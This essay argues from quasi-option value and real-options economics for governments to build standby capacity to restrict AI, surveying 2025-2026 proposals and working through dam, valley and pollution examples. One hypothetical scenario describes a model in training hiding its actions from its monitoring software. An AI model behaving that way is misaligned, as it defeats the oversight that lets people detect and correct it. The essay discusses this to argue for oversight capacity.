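# Quasi-Option Value, Irreversibility and the Case for Building Standby Capacity to Restrict AI

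## What standby capacity to restrict AI is, and who proposes it

Standby capacity to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) is the staff, legal powers, information channels and technical systems that a government builds in advance so that it could limit AI. The government uses it to impose a restriction only if evidence persuades officials that one is necessary. A restriction is a binding limit on developing or deploying AI, such as a complete halt or a cap on the size of training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce a model. Activation is the decision to use the capacity to impose a restriction.

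The main economic argument for paying for standby capacity early comes from the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why it can be worth holding back from an irreversible step while better information is coming. Later writers on "real options" extended the reasoning to costly steps that a firm may take but need not. Applied to AI, the argument is for spending some money now to keep the ability to restrict it, then deciding later, when people know more.

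Standby capacity to restrict AI might consist of a few dozen engineers who can test a model themselves, a register of the data centres big enough to train frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), a law that lets a named official order a company to stop, and a working channel of communication with other governments whose companies train such models. Only the power to restrict would go unused in normal times, since the engineers would keep testing models and companies would keep reporting.

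Standby capacity differs from a pause or a ban, which restricts AI from the day it takes effect, based on existing evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who he thinks has to stop the car, not just slow down.

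Others confuse standby capacity with doing nothing until harm is plain, because both policies let companies build whatever they like today. Under the second policy, governments enforce existing laws, leave the rest to voluntary standards, and start hiring staff and drafting rules if trouble comes. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) sum up that position as letting the market handle it, and object that the hiring and drafting take years.

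Suppose that on a Monday an outside testing group reports that a model still in training has begun to hide its actions from the software that monitors it, and that the company plans to use the model to design its successor the following week. In one country, government engineers already have access to the model, and by Wednesday they have repeated the tests. The ministry knows which data centre hosts the run because the company had to report it. An existing statute lets the minister suspend a run of that size for sixty days, and a judge must review the order within a week. She may sign the order, or, if her engineers could not reproduce the result, let the run continue, having used only a few days of their time.

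In the other country, an official phones the company to ask whether the report is true, but nobody on the government's staff can check the answer. Lawyers spend the week looking for an old emergency power that might be read broadly enough to cover a computation, and by the next Monday the model is working on its successor. The government may still act eventually, but Winter and Bullock expect that unprepared officials would regulate either too harshly or incompetently, harming the industry without helping the public.

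The United States in late 2026 looks more like the second country. In September, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, an Indian news agency's summary of another outlet's commentary, describes the accord as a single page with no enforceable requirements. It argues that the government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess their systems itself. The US does have a public testing body, so the match isn't perfect. But the British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives ten times as much money, according to Bullock (2026) in a shorter version of the *Radical Optionality* argument.

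### The proposals and their authors

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close to the idea. Their authors hold very different views of how dangerous AI is.

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock proposed that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the institutions, flexible powers and sources of information that competent regulation would need later. They call this "radical optionality". They argue that nobody can currently settle scientifically whether the benefits of transformative AI (AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) outweigh the risks, so they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done society more good than harm. They think a treaty against frontier AI development is a bad idea, and they doubt that restraint in democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe if research continued in authoritarian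 states.

Barnett and Scher (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humans will by default lose control and probably go extinct. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting frontier AI worldwide on demand. They want to build it in order to use it, for a halt that might last decades. They add that even people who think the halt is a mistake should want humanity to be able to stop if it chooses to, and that the same machinery would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

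Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, falls in between. In a 2026 essay, he uses the phrase "building the brakes" for giving ourselves the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence emerges that safety requires it. He takes seriously the possibility that without significant restraint humanity will die out or lose power over its future, and he thinks the case for building the option is strong. But he warns that restraint across borders could concentrate power in a few hands or let authoritarian regimes gain ground, and he accepts that later evidence may count against the available forms of restraint even while considerable danger remains.

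*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, has the widest support of any such proposal. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July and 1,171 soon after. The signatories want the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, the stage at which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They argue that competitive pressure will keep any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the option to slow down later but do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

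The signatories differ in how much danger they see. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment about a "deadly race" in which survival depends on slowing down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in calmer terms that coordination mechanisms may be needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, but wants them to slow down enough to do so.

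This agreement among people who otherwise disagree is some evidence for the idea, but not strong evidence, because they aren't all asking for the same thing. Winter and Bullock mostly want expertise and information inside national governments. A country could fund everything on their list and still be unable to stop a training run abroad, which is what Barnett and Scher's machinery is for. Company employees also have their own interest in tools that would slow all companies at once, since a cautious firm falls behind without them.

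### What has become of the letter's request

Since October 2026 the request has led to talks and promises, but no new power to restrict AI. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), as *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports. On 3 December members of the task force met the companies behind the September accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These steps would help the companies understand their own models better, but the auditors will work for the companies, and the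 government still has no power of its own to stop a training run.

The letter mainly asked for an international effort, where there has been more movement but less detail. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a new US–China dialogue in which the two sides expect to compare methods of testing models before release, and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The channel is the most concrete item so far and would count as standby capacity. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the Chinese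 account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control.

Congress could create legal powers, but Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Rob Wiblin openly argues for strong legislation, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* he doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes, even after the Democrats' large gains in the November midterms. He sees signs, though less clear ones, that mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps "kill switches" might get enough votes.

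AI companies have also begun to propose tools of their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text has improved over the first, largest stage of training, and proposed using this measure as a gauge for pacing. Amodei wants legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve their own successors. As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on better ones. Häggström quotes this promise and says he is nearly speechless at how small it is.

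### Some economics, with a dam

Judging whether such capacity is worth its price means reasoning about decisions under uncertainty. A small invented example is enough to introduce the economics.

A town lies below an old dam. Engineers estimate a 10% chance that the dam will give way in a year's time, which would cause $105 million in damage. The council can remove the danger by emptying the reservoir now, at a cost of $20 million in lost water. At 5% interest, $100 million in the bank today grows to $105 million in a year, so the damage has a present value of $100 million.

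The council compares the two choices by expected value, multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Leaving the water has an expected cost of $10 million (10% of $100 million), while emptying the reservoir costs $20 million for certain. On these numbers, the council leaves the water in place.

Now a firm offers to drill into the dam and test it for $3 million. Its tests give a warning for 80% of bad dams and a false warning for 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 dams like this one, 100 would be bad, and 80 of those would get a warning. Of the 900 sound dams, 90 would also get one. Since 80 of the 170 dams with a warning are bad, a council that receives a warning should raise its probability that the dam is bad from 10% to about 47%. Even after a warning from this fairly good test, the dam is slightly more likely to be sound than not. After a clean result, the council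 should lower the probability to about 2%, since only 20 of the remaining 830 dams are bad. Revising a probability in this way is called updating on evidence.

The council should still empty the reservoir after a warning, because a 47% chance of losing $100 million is worse than a certain loss of $20 million. With the tests, the council spends $20 million in the 17% of cases that bring a warning and loses $100 million in the 2% of cases where a bad dam passes. Its average loss is $5.4 million, against $10 million without the tests. The $4.6 million difference is the value of information, so the tests are worth buying at a fee of $3 million.

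That gain comes entirely from the cases in which the tests change the council's decision. If emptying the reservoir cost $60 million, the council would leave the water in place even after a warning, so the tests would be worth nothing to it. They would also be worth nothing if the dam had no sluice gate, because the council could not act on a warning.

Once paid, the fee is a sunk cost, so it should play no part in the council's decision about the water. Likewise, having paid for a sluice gate or for standby capacity is no reason to use it.

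Winter and Bullock defend heavy spending on expected-value grounds. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. For a measure that costs $100 million, the benefit would have to be $2 trillion in the 5% of cases where it works. Stakes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might be that large, but a 5% chance of some positive effect is not a 5% chance of a $2 trillion benefit. Their calculation also leaves out any chance that the measure does harm.

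AI is a harder case than the dam in most respects. There aren't a thousand earlier examples from which to estimate a figure like the dam's 10%, the tests are still under development, and a restriction would delay whatever good AI would have done. A government also couldn't build the capacity to restrict AI in the week after a warning. When is it worth building that capacity now, given that the size of the risk is uncertain, the evidence will probably improve, and the capacity takes a long time to build?

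## Quasi-option value and the value of waiting

The town council could order its tests first and decide about the water afterwards, because drilling left both choices open. In many other decisions, one of the choices is irreversible, and anyone who makes it now can't respond to what people learn later. Economists first worked out the value lost this way for wild land, where a planner must decide whether to build on a valley before anyone knows what it is worth in its natural state.

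Standard cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and recommends the plan with the highest total. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this method overstates the case for development when development is permanent and people expect to know more about the land later. Henry (1974) called this the "irreversibility effect".

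The argument holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who judges a gamble only by its average and likes a coin toss between 0 and 10 exactly as much as a certain 5. Generations of cost-benefit analysts have used averages when better information was on its way, which may seem irrational, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he has done so too.

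### A valley and two periods

Suppose a planner controls a wild valley for two periods. Amounts are in millions of dollars, relative to leaving the valley wild, which counts as 0 in both periods. Building on the valley now brings a gain of 4 in period 1. In period 2, a developed valley will be worth either +10 or −14, with equal chances. The −14 might arise because building wiped out a plant that would have yielded a valuable drug. Development is irreversible, but botanists are studying the valley's plants, and by the start of period 2 they will know which case is true.

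An analyst who works with averages averages +10 and −14 to get −2, and values building now at 4 − 2 = 2. Leaving the valley wild for good is worth 0 and building in period 2 regardless of the news is worth −2, so he recommends building now.

The analyst has overlooked a better plan. The planner can leave the valley wild in period 1, hear from the botanists, and build only if the news is good. Half the time this brings 10, and half the time the valley stays wild and brings 0, so the plan is worth 5 on average. She gives up the early gain of 4 but never risks losing 14. Following the analyst's advice would bring her 3 less on average.

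### The same thing in symbols

The general model follows *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989), with some letters changed. B₁(0) is the benefit in period 1 if the planner leaves the valley wild, and B₁(1) is the benefit if she builds. θ (theta) stands for the fact that is still unknown. B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the benefits in period 2 of a wild and a developed valley, and both may depend on θ. E[ ] means the expected value over the possible values of θ, and max{ } means the larger of the amounts inside.

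Write L for the expected total over both periods when the planner will learn θ before she chooses again, and N for the total when she won't. The number in brackets after L or N is 1 if she builds in period 1 and 0 if she doesn't. Then:

L(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

N(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }

L(1) = N(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

The expressions for L(0) and N(0) differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. A planner who will learn θ can choose the better use of the land for each value of θ before the payoffs are averaged, while one who won't must make a single choice based on the average payoffs. If either planner builds in period 1, she has no choice left in period 2, so learning θ makes no difference and L(1) equals N(1).

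Quasi-option value is L(0) − N(0), the gain from expected learning, given that the planner hasn't built. In the valley it is 5 − 0 = 5. It can't be negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. (The mathematical form of this argument is Jensen's inequality.)

An analyst who ignores learning therefore understates the advantage of not building by exactly the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax, an imaginary charge that he should set against development. With a charge of 5, building now is worth 2 − 5 = −3, compared with 0 for leaving the valley wild, so he makes the right recommendation by the right margin. The same correction raises the threshold that the early gain must exceed to justify building now, from 2 if the planner expects to learn nothing to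 7 if she expects the botanists' report.

In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a partly real case. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn, immune to several major corn viruses, in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Converting that land to other uses would have destroyed any benefit from the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits came to $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, and the quasi-option value to $0.328 billion. On these figures, a planner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas an analyst working with averages would develop for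 any excess. Fisher and Hanemann invented most of the inputs, so the result is best read as illustrating that the correction can be sizeable, here about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development, without being overwhelming.

### Two option values and one decision

Economists who study company investment developed a related idea. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) points out that most investments are sunk, meaning that the firm can't get its money back, but that firms can usually delay them. The ability to invest later resembles a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, brought this "real options" approach to a wide audience.

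The Dixit-Pindyck option value, or value of waiting, is the value of the best plan when the firm can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must invest now or never. In the valley, the best plan with waiting is worth 5 and the best now-or-never plan, which is to build, is worth 2, so the value of waiting is 3.

Fisher claimed in 1997 that this is the same quantity as quasi-option value in a different notation, but in the valley example one is 3 and the other 5. His algebra cancels the benefits of period 1 in a subtraction, which is correct only if the planner would leave the valley wild in period 1 whether or not she expected to learn anything. Here she waits if she expects to learn and builds if she doesn't, so the benefits don't cancel.

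Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, whose journal version came out in 2014, credits Mensink and Requate with clearing up the confusion in 2005 and gives a general formula that links the two values. In a case like the valley, where waiting is the best plan for someone who will learn, and building now beats never building, it reduces to this:

value of waiting = quasi-option value + N(0) − N(1) = 5 + 0 − 2 = 3

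N(0) is the value of leaving the valley unbuilt to a planner who will never learn more, and N(1) is the value of building now. Quasi-option value is measured from N(0), which is 0. The value of waiting is measured from N(1), which is 2, because a planner who could not wait would build.

The table below varies the gain that building brings in period 1 and keeps everything else the same.

| Gain in period 1 | Worth of building now | Worth of waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Value of waiting | Best plan |
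|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Wait |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Build now |

Quasi-option value is 5 in every row, including the one where the planner should build at once, so she should decide by the value of waiting instead. If it is positive, she should wait. If it is zero, she should build now when building is worth more than nothing, and otherwise leave the valley alone. Similarly, a positive quasi-option value of waiting does not by itself justify a pause in AI development, because almost any irreversible step has one. Whether a pause is right depends on whether that value outweighs the losses from delay.

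A planner who looks only at quasi-option value can also act too soon. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so investing today is worth 1 on average. If money received next period counts for 90% of the same amount today, the quasi-option value is 0.45, and a planner who compared it with 1 would invest at once. But even if no news arrives, being able to invest next period is worth another 0.9, which Traeger calls the simple option value. Waiting is worth 1.35 in total, so she should wait. If money next period counted for only 60%, waiting would be worth 0.9 and she should invest today.

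The economist Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the bottom row of the table, that net benefit is 5 − 6 = −1, while the quasi-option value is still 5. They also point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible steps are always wrong. The original article says that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken", only that the lost flexibility reduces its benefits.

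They agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit that an analyst can measure and add to the total, the way one could with the pleasure people take in a view. A planner who has valued the wait-and-learn plan at 5 has already included it, and adding another 5 would count it twice. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, quotes a later book by Freeman and colleagues to the same effect. Anyone who already knows the best strategy has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. The concept is mainly useful for showing people who work with averages how large their error is.

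It remains fairly unclear how much quasi-option value matters in practice, because the OECD chapter could find only a handful of empirical studies. One, on forests in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest than the averages suggested, but that it mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to people in other countries. Another asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, and found that the cost of committing now, without another year to learn more, came to over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. Neither result carries over to AI, where the range of possible outcomes is much wider and there is no record of past cases to estimate from. Still, the Costa Rican study is a useful warning that a government could spend a lot of effort on the option value of waiting and get the decision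 wrong because it estimated the harm itself poorly.

### The value of information and partial development

The value of information for the botanists' report, calculated as for the dam tests, is 3, since the planner gets 5 if she expects the report and 2 if she doesn't. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information but that one bounds the other. His joint paper with Fisher makes clear that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information.

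Quasi-option value differs from the value of information because it assumes that the planner hasn't built. In the original example, a planner who expects no report would be 2 worse off if she didn't build, and quasi-option value includes the benefit of making up that loss. When the early gain is 8, the report is worth nothing because she should build either way, yet the quasi-option value is still 5. When the early gain is only 1, she would leave the valley wild even without a report, and both values are 5. A government deciding how much to spend on the research should therefore use the value of information, which is 3 in the original example.

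All of this assumes that the planner either builds on the whole valley or leaves all of it wild. To simplify the results, Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so a tenth of the valley brings a tenth of every amount, and the best plan is always all or nothing. Hanemann notes that some of the conclusions need changing when the planner can choose any area in between.

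Suppose that building on the whole valley still brings an early gain of 4, but that the rate of gain now falls steadily from 8 per whole valley on the best hectare to 0 on the last. Period 2 gains and losses are still proportional to area. An analyst who uses averages expects developed land to lose at a rate of 2 in period 2, so he builds until the early gain falls to that rate, at 75% of the valley. A planner who expects the botanists' report knows that she can build on the rest if the news is good, so developing a hectare early affects period 2 only if the news is bad. Bad news has a probability of one half and brings losses at a rate of 14, so her expected loss rate is 7 and she builds on only 12.5%.

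Learning still makes the planner more cautious here, but she now needs a correction for each additional hectare instead of a single figure for the valley. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defines this correction as the value of one more unit of untouched land with better information minus its value without that information. The correction is not guaranteed to favour preservation in this general setting, but he proves that it does for a broad class of cases, such as extracting a mineral or harvesting a forest that regrows.

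The general result requires that keeping more land wild raises the value of learning by enough to offset what the planner gives up. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail if people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another. Most decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how many people may use a system or how much research it may do unsupervised. The simple all-or-nothing result can guide these decisions but doesn't prove that the effect holds for them.

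### Why only bad news gives waiting its value

A quicker way to get the right answer for the valley is to compare the expected loss from building now with the gain given up by waiting. Building now turns out to be a mistake in half of all cases, and the mistake loses 14, so the expected loss is 7. Waiting gives up the early gain of 4. The planner should therefore wait, and the value of waiting is the difference, 3. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, published 1983) gives the general rule that an investor should commit only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that later news will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

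This calculation does not use the +10. If the good outcome were +100, waiting would still beat building now by 3. Building now would be worth 4 + 50 − 7 = 47 on average, while waiting would be worth 50, because the planner could still build after good news. If the bad outcome were −20 instead of −14, waiting would beat building now by 6. An investor should therefore sometimes delay a project with a very high expected return and immediately start one with a barely positive return. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, calls Bernanke's result the "Bad News Principle".

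The chance of bad news makes waiting better than building now, but good outcomes still matter because the chance of one makes waiting better than giving up on the project. If both possible outcomes were negative, a planner who had waited would leave the valley wild whatever the botanists found, so their research would be worth nothing to her. Graham-Tomasi makes the same point about his more general model, in which learning increases caution only if some of the possible news is good and some is bad.

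Bernanke wanted to explain why business investment collapses and recovers over short periods. He imagined a country whose foreign energy suppliers suddenly form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms could buy energy-saving machines or energy-intensive ones, and either might look better than keeping the money idle. But a firm can't convert one type into the other, so it may wait until the cartel's future becomes clearer. If enough firms wait, investment falls sharply across the economy even though few people have become pessimistic about the long run.

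The principle weakens the popular argument that AI's benefits will be too large to put off. Winter and Bullock's optimistic rule of thumb about new technologies describes the average outcome, which isn't enough to decide when to take an irreversible step. If a delay only postpones the benefits by a year, their total size drops out of the comparison, just as the +100 did. The losses during that year still count, and they might well be large, since people would die of diseases that AI could perhaps have helped to cure. The example also leaves out permanent losses from waiting, which a restriction on AI might well cause.

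### An older meaning of "option value"

Ten years before Arrow and Fisher, the economist Burton Weisbrod used the term "option value" for something else. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of wanting to visit a national park next year, and the visit would be worth $100 to them beyond what it cost. On average the park is worth $50 to them. But if the family dislikes risk, they might pay $55 today for a guarantee that the park will still be open. The extra $5 is option value in Weisbrod's sense.

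That $5 comes from risk aversion, and a risk-neutral family would pay exactly $50. This kind of option value can arise even if nobody learns anything and the park's closure is reversible. It can also be negative, because a family that pays a fixed sum whether or not it visits is taking a risk too. Arrow and Fisher chose the name "quasi-option value" to distinguish their idea from this one, but some later writers dropped the "quasi", so readers of the older literature have to check which meaning an author intends.

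The difference matters in arguments about AI. A person who wants to pay for caution because the worst outcomes frighten her has a reason closer to Weisbrod's. Her opponent may answer that governments should judge large public decisions by their averages. That answer doesn't defeat Arrow and Fisher's argument, which is also based on averages and requires only that people calculate them for every available plan, including deciding later.

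### Removing the conditions one at a time

According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value can change a decision only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The valley example has all three.

If there is no uncertainty, the planner gains nothing by waiting. Suppose everyone knows that a developed valley will be worth +10 in period 2. Building now brings 14 in total and building later brings 10, so she should build now. If everyone knows that it will be worth −14, building now brings −10 and she should never build. Quasi-option value is zero in both cases. She holds back in the second case only because the project is bad, and she will never need to reconsider.

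Next, suppose the planner could clear the buildings and restore the valley at no cost. She would build now, take the gain of 4, keep the buildings on good news and remove them on bad news, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. Waiting is worth only 5. The formula still gives a quasi-option value of 5, because the botanists' report would still help a planner who hadn't built. But the report now helps a planner who has built by just as much, raising her total from 4 to 9, so it no longer favours either choice. This may be why some economists, according to the OECD chapter, regard uncertainty and learning as the important features and irreversibility as secondary.

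Most real steps lie somewhere between free to undo and impossible to undo. If clearing the valley costs c, the planner pays it only after bad news, so building now is worth 9 − c/2, which beats waiting as long as c is below 8. To justify waiting, a planner therefore needs to show that undoing the step would be expensive compared with the gain from going ahead, but not that the step is permanent. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't collect the copies, so publication is much more like building in the valley.

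If there is no learning, waiting is worth 0 and building now is worth 2, so the planner should build. The outcome is as uncertain and as permanent as before, but by waiting she would give up 4 in period 1 and face the same gamble in period 2. Bernanke makes this point when he writes that uncertainty has no effect on investment if nobody expects the uncertainty to shrink soon. Anyone who argues for delaying AI because its effects are unknown therefore also needs some reason to think that people will know more by the end of the delay.

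Waiting can still be the better choice when the information is imperfect. Suppose there is only some chance that the botanists will finish in time, and that the planner leaves the valley wild if they don't. Waiting is then worth 5 multiplied by that chance, so it beats building now if the chance is above 40%. Or suppose that they certainly finish but sometimes get the answer wrong, as the dam tests did. If they are right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.6, slightly more than building now. At 75% the two are equal, and below that she should build, even though the botanists' answer could still be informative.

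The value of waiting also depends on where the learning comes from. In the valley, the botanists learn whether or not anyone builds, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Freeman had considered the case in which people learn only by developing, where Arrow and Fisher's conclusion does not follow. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells off the coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If the planner could learn about the valley only by building on it, leaving it wild would be worth 0, and building at once would be better.

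She could do better still by building on a small part of the valley first. Suppose a tenth of the valley brings a tenth of every amount, and that building on a tenth is enough to reveal whether the outcome is good or bad. The trial brings 0.4 in period 1. If the outcome is good, she builds on the rest and gets 10. If it is bad, she loses 1.4. The plan is worth 0.4 + 5 − 0.7 = 4.7, far more than the 2 from building everywhere at once. If she had to build on half the valley to find out, the plan would be worth 3.5. Fisher and Hanemann therefore say that such cases depend on whether development is the only way to learn and how much development learning requires. They argue that the uncertainty in most land disputes is about environmental costs, which scientists can study without building anything. The published version, *Quasi-option value* (1987), calls the finding that quasi-option value is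 positive "surprisingly robust". The argument is harder to apply to AI than to wild land, because researchers learn about dangerous behaviour partly by building the models that might show it.

The example also assumes that the planner can refuse permission in period 2, which isn't on the list of conditions. If developers will build in period 2 whatever she says, a report of bad news is useless to her. Leaving the valley wild in period 1 is then worth −2, and she would do better to build at once, which is worth 2.

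## Irreversibility on both sides

The planner in the valley could always build later, so by waiting she gave up only the early gain. Most large public decisions are harder because waiting also causes permanent losses. Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate change and other pollution problems.

Burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air that later governments can't quickly remove. Cutting emissions means spending money that can't be recovered, for example on scrubbers that clean power station smoke or on replacing machines that still worked. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both facts. It is too quick to recommend a policy when it ignores the sunk cost, and too slow when it ignores the lasting damage. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*,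 describes two opposite ways to hedge. Society can emit less than the averages suggest, in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves a waste.

### Which irreversibility wins

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage each year it stays in the environment, and nature removes 2% of the stock each year. Society can end the emissions permanently by spending $2 billion that it cannot recover. In ten years everyone will learn whether the annual damage per ton is really $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At 4% interest, ending the emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so an analyst using the average damage per ton would recommend it.

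The alternative is to wait ten years and pay only if the damage turns out to be $30. At $10, ending the emissions would prevent only $1.25 billion of damage, which isn't worth $2 billion. On average, waiting saves $1.330 billion, because society pays later or, half the time, not at all. It also adds $1.243 billion of damage, because pollution builds up for ten years and, if the damage is only $10, keeps building up after that. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million.

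That margin is thin, and changing one assumption can reverse it. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Nature removes only 1% of the pollutant a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Society can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
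| Damage turns out to be $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

A longer-lasting pollutant favours acting now, and so does a policy that is easier to undo. But being able to undo a policy helps only if society would do so. If society could recover only half the cost, the answer would stay the same as in the original example, because nobody would restart emissions that do $1.25 billion of damage to get $1 billion back. For the same reason, a sunset clause on an AI law is worth little if legislators would always renew the law.

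With the wider range of damage, the average is still $20 a ton, but waiting is clearly better. Raising the worse outcome from $30 to $40 doesn't help the case for acting at once, because society ends the emissions after bad news under either plan. Once the news arrives, the plans differ only if it is good, when waiting has saved society from paying for a policy it would regret. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the mirror image of Bernanke's rule about bad news. People who want to restrict AI now therefore have to show what irreparable harm could occur during the wait, not just describe a worse catastrophe.

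In Pindyck's example, a society that waits ten years can still act at the same price, and the only harm from waiting is ten years of extra pollution. If an AI disaster could happen during the wait, or could make a later restriction useless, waiting would do far more harm than it does in his model.

When society can act at any moment, the theory favors delay more strongly. In Pindyck's 1998 model, the damage per ton changes unpredictably over time. Without that uncertainty, society should end the emissions once the damage reaches $16 a ton. If the damage typically moves by 20% in a year, society should wait until it reaches $32, and if it moves by 40%, until about $60. More uncertainty always means a longer wait in this model, though the effect is smaller for pollutants that decay slowly. Pindyck says this result depends on his assumption that all the costs of the policy are sunk, which he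 admits may be extreme.

In an earlier model of Kolstad's, which Pindyck describes, the result depends heavily on that assumption. If none of the cost is sunk, the faster people learn, the less they should emit now, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If part of it is sunk, faster learning can justify emitting either more or less now. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh the permanence of environmental damage. But in some simulations that include catastrophes avoidable by early action, the build-up of greenhouse gases matters more.

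*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives a rule that applies whether the irreversible step is acting or failing to act. Its example is a lake that people pollute for too long. Another fish replaces the trout, which may never come back even after the water is clean, so failing to act is the irreversible step. An analyst who has ignored future information should correct the case for acting now by adding the value of that information to a society that has acted, minus its value to one that hasn't. The correction favours acting if the lake is easy to ruin and the clean-up is easy to stop, because the information is then worth more to the society that acted. It favours waiting if the lake recovers by itself but nobody can resell the treatment plant. For AI, then, we should ask which choice leaves people better able to use what they learn.

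### When expecting to learn calls for less caution

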